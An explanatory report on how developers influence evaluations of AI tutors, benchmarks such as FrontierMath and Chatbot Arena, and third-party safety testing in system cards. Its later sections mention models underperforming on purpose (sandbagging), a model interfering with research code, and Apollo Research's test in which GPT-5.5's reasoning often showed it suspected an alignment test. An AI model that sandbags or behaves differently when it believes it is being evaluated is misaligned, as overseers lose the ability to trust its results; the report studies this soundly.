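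The second comparison in the example is an intent-to-treat analysis. It keeps students in their randomly assigned groups, so diligent students are about equally common in both. It also estimates the average effect a district would get from buying the program, given how much its students would use it.

The drawback is that it dilutes real benefits. Suppose the program does raise the scores of its 100 users by 0.20. The intent-to-treat effect is only 0.02, and with 1,000 students in each group the standard error is about 0.045, so the trial would very probably miss it. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing by the share who used the program:

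0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20

This is much better than comparing the users directly with all controls, which would give 0.60. But it assumes the program had no effect on the other 900, and it multiplies the standard error by ten, to 0.45. When few students use a program, even a good trial can provide little information about its effect on those who do.

Reviewers differ in how they treat results based on usage. The What Works Clearinghouse can pass a randomized trial that drops light users, but only with reservations. Evidence for ESSA is stricter and rejects comparisons between students who received a specified "dose" and students who received none. In a quasi-experiment, it requires the program group to include everyone with any exposure, although a company could apparently still leave out students who never logged in.

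The federal law is more lenient, since its third tier of evidence includes correlational studies. A study that Evidence for ESSA would reject could therefore make a program eligible for school improvement funds.

### Google and Eedi's trial of LearnLM

Some makers of AI tutors have run randomized trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching, on Eedi's online mathematics platform. Staff at Google and Eedi ran the trial and wrote the report. Google's work was part of its LearnLM project, and Eedi credits five foundations with funding its research, including the Rockefeller and Walton Family foundations.

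The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools that already used Eedi for an hour a week. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint after a wrong answer and 74 to receive tutoring by online chat. The platform then randomly assigned each tutoring session either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before the student saw them. The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. A later review of all 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

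The team measured learning by students' answers to Eedi's own multiple-choice questions:

| Share of students answering correctly | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most, because it covers a question on a new topic that students answered without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The team put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. This is decent evidence, but it corresponds roughly to p = 0.13, which is not significant. The team gave the 5.5 points without the interval in the report's summary and called the result "a clear advantage" in the main text. LearnLM's lead over hints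 was much more certain, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4.

Missing answers could also have affected the comparison with human tutors. The team counted only students who began the next unit on the same day, which happened after 75% of the human tutors' sessions (376 of 504) and 70% of LearnLM's (328 of 467). The difference may be due to chance, but tutors reported that LearnLM's persistent questions frustrated some students, who may have been more likely to stop. Counting 20 more LearnLM sessions would have raised its share to 75%. If students had answered wrongly in all 20, which is close to a worst case, the unadjusted gap would have fallen from 5.1 points to about 1.

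The comparison with hints was not fully intent-to-treat, because the team counted a tutoring session as a hint if the student cancelled it before the first message. This may have moved some impatient students into the hint group. The team argues that it hardly affected the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, because students didn't know which they were about to get. That seems right unless one kind of session was slower to start.

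The team acknowledges several limits. Students switched between human tutors and LearnLM, so the trial could not measure the effect of using LearnLM over time. Tutors said they had learned from LearnLM's questions and may have used them in their own sessions, which would narrow the gap between the tutors and LearnLM. Mathematics questions have precise answers, so the results provide little evidence about subjects like history. The team recommends longer trials that give each student one kind of support and use external standardized tests. The trial also didn't test LearnLM without a qualified teacher checking every message, though a school trying to save money would probably want to use an AI tutor that way.

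### How the LearnLM trial would fare in a tier review

The random assignment would survive a review by Evidence for ESSA, but the trial would fail several other requirements:

| Evidence for ESSA's rule | The LearnLM trial |
|---|---|
| Schools in the United States | Schools in the UK |
| At least ten weeks | Seven weeks |
| At least 350 students for a Strong rating | 165 students |
| An independent test, or a good reason for using another | Eedi's own questions |
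| A comparison with ordinary practice | Hints probably qualify, but the automatic sessions with human tutors probably don't |

The What Works Clearinghouse would not object to the trial's length or size, but under its 2025 protocol it generally rejects single-question measures. The trial's result on new topics is based on one question per session. Reviewers might make an exception because the sessions covered many different questions.

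Failing the rules on country and length doesn't mean that the trial was badly run. If a reviewer waived those rules and accepted Eedi's questions, the best-supported finding would be that live tutoring works better than written hints. That finding is useful but only partly about AI, because human tutors also did better than hints on those questions.

Google's next trial was stronger in several ways, although the developer still ran it. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM Team and Fab AI, describes a preregistered trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029). According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials, 1,637 students remained at the end, and attrition was unrelated to which group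 a class was in.

### An independent trial of Khanmigo

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Their funders were a foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a center that supports randomized trials. Khan Academy supplied usage data and advice about the platform but no funding.

The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school. Struggling students in those grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions, while those in other grades continued with their usual sessions. In 14 of the 18 schools, the usual sessions also included some practice software. The researchers measured the outcome with a standardized test that the district already gave to all its students.

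The intent-to-treat effect was about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, which was not quite statistically significant. It was 0.02 in the first year and a statistically significant 0.08 in the second, when students practiced more. These gains were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor.

How students used Khanmigo may explain this result. Almost all students (96%) tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence about structured practice than about what an AI tutor can do for a student who talks to it.

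*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment that examined the AI tutor separately. Results on a delayed test were most encouraging when students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, the gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated in material the students had practiced.

The main trial also shows that dropping students doesn't always flatter a product. Students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and by the final term 40% of the sample had left. If the program worked, dropping them would have removed some of the students it had helped most. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis, then divided the second-year effect by the share of students still in the sessions:

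0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He argues that it better reflects the program's effect on students who kept using it, especially since most of the comparison schools used other software. His argument is reasonable, and the post also reports the smaller effects and the low use of Khanmigo. But Khan describes the 0.14 as a comparison of students who stayed in the program for the whole second year, when it is actually the effect on everyone assigned, scaled up. It would be too high if students who left the sessions kept some of the benefit.

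The difference between the LearnLM and Khanmigo results isn't an estimate of the developer effect, because the trials also differed in design. In the LearnLM trial, Eedi's platform started a tutoring session automatically after a mistake, while students usually had to seek out Khanmigo. The LearnLM trial measured answers to the next few questions, and the Khanmigo trial measured scores on a broad test months later.

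### The Stanford review

Few studies of AI in education still provide strong evidence of cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review in November 2026 and found 52 such studies among 1,686 papers. Many of the other papers were not designed to test cause and effect, but most of those that were also fell short. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, and 32 met the standard.

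Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash model screened the papers first, and researchers then reviewed those it passed. The reviewers acknowledge that the model may have rejected some good studies.

Students seemed to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when it did their work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Students often liked AI tools that did not improve their learning, so high satisfaction in a developer's user survey is weak evidence that students learn from its product. Most studies of student tools took place in colleges, and only five of the new ones were in American schools. The review found no good evidence on whether gains last.

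The LearnLM trial is among the 52. The review's summary table lists its result as "superior knowledge transfer to novel topics" and doesn't mention that the interval includes zero. Someone who read only this independent review would therefore see the developers' confident version of the result. The table also doesn't list who funded each study, so readers can't use it to check whether developers' trials of AI tutors report larger effects than independent ones.

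### Why developers' trials are still useful

Developers hold data that outside researchers need. Khan Academy shared the records that Oreopoulos and Low needed to find out how little students talked to Khanmigo. A company can also use such data to improve its product before anyone commits to a large trial. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran a series of tests of Khanmigo, tracking measures such as how long students waited for a reply.

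Speed is another advantage. The LearnLM team used students' ordinary answers on the platform, so it did not have to write a new test or wait for an exam. The Khanmigo trial took two years, and Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to activate during practice, so the results describe an older version. Even with the faster LearnLM trial, Google had built the model's teaching abilities into Gemini by the time the report appeared, and was advising others to use Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

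Fast trials can also lose many students. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect of 0.33 for Medly, an AI tutor, in science classes for 14- to 16-year-olds in the UK. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last one. The control group lost 33% of its students and the Medly group lost 28%. The paper describes the result as intent-to-treat and notes that the uneven losses could have biased it.

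Developers are also right that the amount of practice matters. Oreopoulos and Low estimated a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations per hour on Khan Academy, although the estimate is imprecise. Schools have some control over those hours. According to Holt, the Harvard study of DreamBox found that teachers' and schools' practices explained more of the variation in use than students' preferences did. A principal who can reserve time for a program and make sure students use it could reasonably expect a larger gain than the average at schools that can't.

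Many schools will struggle to get students to use a product as much as its developer recommends. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutoring program that students were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. A developer that reports its product's effect at the recommended dose should therefore also report how many students reached that dose, alongside the effect on everyone assigned to the product. Holt found that companies usually put the number of students who reached the dose in a footnote, if they publish it at all.

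## Developer influence on two AI benchmarks, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

The makers of learning software often run their own trials. In AI, outside organizations run many of the best-known benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, but developers can still influence the results. The terms between a developer and an evaluator are often private. Those for FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena became public, largely because participants complained. Both benchmarks test ability rather than safety. FrontierMath poses hard mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer.

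### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of math problems, in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have appeared in any model's training data, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%.

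That same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned the company. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a contractor for Epoch complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

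- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement to the public. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

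Epoch acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract doesn't fully explain why they heard so late. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologized and said that Epoch had told some mathematicians about the funding, but not systematically and without naming OpenAI. Some contributors may have thought they were helping the public monitor AI, and might have refused to write problems that one company could use to improve its models.

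### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

OpenAI had privileged access to the problems, and the public learned of this late. Nobody has shown that the company trained o3 on them. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to do so, and OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-back problems, which Epoch was still preparing.

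Several people who replied to the LessWrong post worried that a company could avoid training on a set of problems but still use it to compare many experimental models and keep the designs that do best. OpenAI could have done this every day, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. OpenAI's denial covers this use for o3, but outsiders could not verify it.

Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power per problem, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Some arithmetic suggests that the different problems were not the whole reason:

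- OpenAI's test: 25% of 180 = 45 problems solved
- Epoch's test: 10% of 290 = 29 problems solved

If nearly all of the 180 problems were also in the larger set, the o3 that OpenAI tested solved more of them than the released o3 solved in the whole set. Computing power probably explains much of the difference, since OpenAI had said in December that it used "aggressive" settings to score more than 25%. The announced score could therefore be accurate and still mislead a customer, as can the results of a school trial that includes coaching no paying school will get.

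The o3 gap was also unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely.

The held-back problems are a better test for memorized answers, because a model that had memorized solutions in training should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer holds than on the held-back ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. By then the benchmark had a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a harder set (Tier 4).

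| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on those | 52% | 25% |
| Its score on the rest | 42% | 55% |

The model did better on the exposed problems in Tiers 1–3 and worse on them in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, five of those eight were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

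These results are good evidence against large-scale memorization, but the held-back sets are small. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of roughly ±15 points, so an advantage of up to 25 points is still possible. The comparison also doesn't cover o3, and it can't show whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between designs, because a better design would solve more of the held-back problems too.

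### FrontierMath since the dispute

Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test the model Grok 4. Epoch said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result. For FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch withheld 20 problems entirely from OpenAI, whereas in Tiers 1–3 it had withheld only solutions.

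Epoch AI also changed the funding for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of problems that were unsolved at its release. A grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supported the work. Companies can pay to use the programs that check answers, and Epoch commits to offering everyone access on the same terms.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the original problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Both of o3's scores come from the original version, and those errors may have distorted them more than OpenAI's access did.

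The best models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's private Tier 4 problems. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. In the same table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, or 36 of 41. Anthropic did not have OpenAI's exclusive access, so a company evidently doesn't need that access to score very well.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

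Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators, formerly called LMArena and now Arena, turn these votes into a score for each model.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports and games. It assigns each model a strength, π, so that:

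chance that A beats B = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance, even if no vote has compared the two directly. The operators then convert strengths to a points scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the largest companies had an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena, even though no developer writes the questions or counts the votes. Many of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few votes. The team also included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

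### Meta's 27 private variants

Developers could enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels, see how they scored, and decide which to release. The operators published scores only for publicly available models, so developers could keep a weak variant's score private by not releasing the variant.

Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their developers. They found 27 variants from Meta, all in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. In its reply to the paper, LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27.

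TechCrunch reported that Meta published one score at launch, close to the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The score came from a different model than the one Meta released for download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Chatbot Arena's operators, who said the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators added the downloadable version to Chatbot Arena and said they would tighten their rules.

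### The best of many scores

Each score depends partly on luck, because a variant might get easy questions or generous voters. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the highest score is therefore also selecting for luck, which raises the published score even if no variant is better than the others.

The size of this effect depends on how noisy a score is. For a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its win rate is about 1.6 percentage points (0.5 / √1,000). Each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points.

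Singh and colleagues' own experiment fits this estimate. They secretly submitted the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 21 points, which imply a standard error of about 11.

When a company tests several equally good variants, the best score will on average exceed the true one by:

c × standard error

The multiplier c comes from the normal distribution and grows with the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The highest of 27 scores is therefore about two standard errors too high on average:

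| Variants tested | Votes for each | Standard error | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 | 17 |
| 27 | 1,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 6.3 | 14 |

A 22-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can affect rank substantially. The two copies of Cohere's model were 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

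Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, in which case choosing the highest score also tends to find a better model, so 22 points is not an estimate of Meta's gain. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²) = 23, so the highest will be about 46 points above the average. By the formula Simpson used for school trials, 20² / (20² + 11²) = 77% of that lead is real. The company gets a model that is about 35 points better than its average variant, and the other 11 points of the lead are luck.

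Singh and colleagues also tried this with two versions of a larger Cohere model. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine models ranked between them. Chance could again have produced a difference this large, but a company would naturally release the higher-scoring version.

The paper's larger estimates are less reliable. In a simulation, the team drew variants' scores from a distribution centered on 1200 and recorded the maximum. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Either figure could be right, depending on how much the variants' scores are assumed to vary.

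### Unequal access to data

Companies also gain data from taking part, because each visitor's question goes to two models before the visitor votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, but those from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. A company that hosts its own model sees every question the model receives, whereas a developer whose model is hosted elsewhere may have to request a 20% sample.

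The questions are useful for training because many recur. About 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To find out how much they help, the team trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model as judge:

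| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain that the paper reports. Scores on MMLU did not improve, so the training seems to have helped with the kind of questions that Chatbot Arena's visitors ask rather than with questions in general. This resembles a vocabulary test that covers only the words a program taught, though here the developer didn't write the test. The experiment shows that training models this way would have been worthwhile for a company, but not that any company did so.

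### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the charge of favoritism. LMArena wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues believed that many developers had not known they could do this, and Cohere had submitted none before the study. An equal right to test variants would still favor companies that can afford to make as many as 27.

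LMArena was right that the two copies of Cohere's model did not have significantly different scores, but a company can benefit from choosing the higher score even without a significant difference. LMArena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a gain of 112% there doesn't translate into the same gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had already cited a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, which makes some benefit on the leaderboard likely but doesn't establish its size.

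LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is 2.3 percentage points below LMArena's figure.

Chatbot Arena's operators estimated that private testing raises a model's score by about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table above. They added that the excess disappears as new votes come in. For example, if a model's score combines 1,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, an excess of 22 points falls to about 7. This is a good argument about the long-run ranking, but companies advertise their scores at launch, when the excess is largest.

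LMArena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. Selection can find real improvements, as in the example where 35 of the 46 points were real, but "better" here means winning more votes on Chatbot Arena. Meta's customized model won many votes, but people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model.

### The rules now

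Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still lets companies test many variants in private and withdraw them. Arena now marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The operators originally planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel.

A company that wants a score at launch for a model not yet available outside Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two versions differ. Once testing of a public model has begun, the company can't stop it or withhold the score. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, though the official list named only 47.

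These rules address much of the luck and the switch between versions. But Arena did not adopt the paper's two main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to a few private variants, perhaps three. Readers of a preliminary score still can't tell whether it was the company's only score or the best of 27.

### Access to the test and choice of the result

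The two benchmarks separate the effect of access to the test from the effect of choosing which results to publish. OpenAI could study most of FrontierMath's problems and solutions, but it couldn't stop Epoch from publishing a score of 10% for o3. On Chatbot Arena, Meta couldn't count the votes or write the questions, but it could keep 26 scores private, much as an education company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Secret questions wouldn't have prevented that, because the best of 27 scores is too high even if the model has never seen the test. Publishing every score wouldn't correct the results of a model that had already seen the answers.

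A newer benchmark guards against both. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, so no developer could have had the solutions. Each model gets one attempt per problem and $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts with larger budgets, spending over $220,000 in total, and the number solved rose to five. Epoch reported the extra solutions separately and left the score at 3% instead of raising it to 7%.

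The protection against leaked answers won't last, because solutions become public as people and AI systems find them. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29. Epoch plans to compare future models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

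## Who runs and pays for the safety tests in system cards

The FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena disputes each concerned a single benchmark. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. The cards cited 519 evaluations, and developers ran 68% of them in-house.

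The system cards include about 353 internal evaluations and 166 external ones, or roughly five and two per card. The same few outside organizations appear in the cards of several developers, and some of these organizations are funded by developers they help evaluate.

The evaluators' funding comes mostly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The paper found it significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. For example, if 20 equally active funders made 100 grants at random, each would make about five, and 20 grants from one funder would be very hard to attribute to luck. Some concentration is expected, though, because foundations differ greatly in size and only some care about AI safety. The more practical concern is that much of the outside testing could disappear if a few funders lost interest.

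The mapping's main limit is that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. As in Wolf's school studies, an undisclosed payment from a developer would make an evaluator look more independent than it is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects, judges independence by outward signs because the contract terms are undisclosed.

Developers also choose what goes into a system card. Leicht points out that they can boost the findings they like through the access they give and the results they feature. The 68% covers only the tests that developers chose to cite, which may differ from the full set of tests that took place. It also counts each test equally, although one careful outside assessment can be more useful to a reader than ten routine internal benchmarks.

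### An outside assessment at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside assessors and includes excerpts from its contracts. The work takes three forms:

- **Independent evaluation:** outsiders test a model with their own methods. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things.
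- **Methodology review:** outsiders check OpenAI's methods and results. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so they spent several weeks reviewing it. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.
- **Expert probing:** specialists try their own scenarios and rate how much the model helps. Biology experts did this for GPT-5 with a helpful-only version.

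The assessor first signs a non-disclosure agreement. In one of the published excerpts, confidential information includes OpenAI's technology and business, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the contract. An assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

OpenAI then supplies the model, by default a version intended for release, but assessors can get more access when the test requires it. For GPT-5, they received early versions, and those working on biology and hacking tested the model both with and without its safeguards. Several assessors could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to keep the test data.

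OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Evaluators want this rule too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that their proposed minimum conditions for independent work cover contingent pay, model access and recusal. The rule removes the crudest incentive to report good results, but a firm that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to keep its client happy. OpenAI did not list who accepted payment, so readers can't tell from its account whether, for example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was paid for its work on GPT-5.

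The assessor may publish noncommercial research if OpenAI first approves it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpt doesn't limit its approval to those grounds. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after this review.

The contracts also treat model versions differently. Results from an unreleased model are confidential. After a launch, that restriction no longer covers results from the released version, but it still covers results from early versions and versions without safeguards, because the public never received them. In one contract, most confidentiality ends after two years, but trade secrets stay protected. If OpenAI blocked an assessor's report, the assessor could repeat some of its tests on the released model, though customers would already be using it by then. It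 couldn't repeat the tests that needed special access, which are often the most informative.

### Terms at other companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight developers in November 2025, partly from their answers to a survey. It found no mention of external safety testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined. The other five gave outsiders quite different terms:

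| Developer | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pre-release versions | Not stated | After company review, with possible redactions |
| OpenAI | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Approval needed for pre-release tests, but not for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | A version with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff write the reports |
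| xAI | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redactions |
| Z.ai | A version without safety training or filters | Not stated | No approval needed after release |

Google DeepMind paid its outside testers and let them choose their methods. The testers then handed over their data and analyses, and company staff rated how serious the findings were. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its testers, so the public cannot find out who else funds them.

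OpenAI let evaluators check its summaries of their findings for accuracy but had the final say over what went into the system card. Its external tests finished after its staff had begun using the model widely, while xAI and Z.ai reported that theirs finished before that point. The timing matters because some risks, such as a model interfering with research code, arise inside the company before the public launch.

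Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and need the evaluators' permission to store or analyze the test data. But a signatory can go without an outside evaluator if its model is already proven to be as safe as another, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

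### More access and more redactions in 2026

Evaluators gained better access during 2026. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, OpenAI said it was giving evaluators specific advice on elicitation and asked them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. Results also depend on a test's token budget. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

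Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows what deeper access adds. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but its reasoning gave a cause for caution that the answers alone would not have revealed. In 52% of these samples, the reasoning contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

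Evaluators have also won better publication terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. It also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

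Anthropic used that power almost immediately. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

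An evaluator inside the company learns much more, but readers must therefore take more of its conclusions on trust. Testing a public model may reveal less, but the evaluator can publish nearly everything and others can repeat its work. Closer access still seems worthwhile if the evaluator can say what is missing, as METR could.

### How the evaluators are funded

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. But it uses a significant number of free tokens from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI counts free use of its models as compensation, so whether METR is "unpaid" depends on the definition. If the companies withdrew the tokens, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

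Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI and xAI, but most of its support comes from donors. Its *Funders* page lists five grants since March 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, totaling $34.6 million. The largest, $22.7 million, came in October 2026. Coefficient Giving probably matters more to Epoch's survival than any one developer does.

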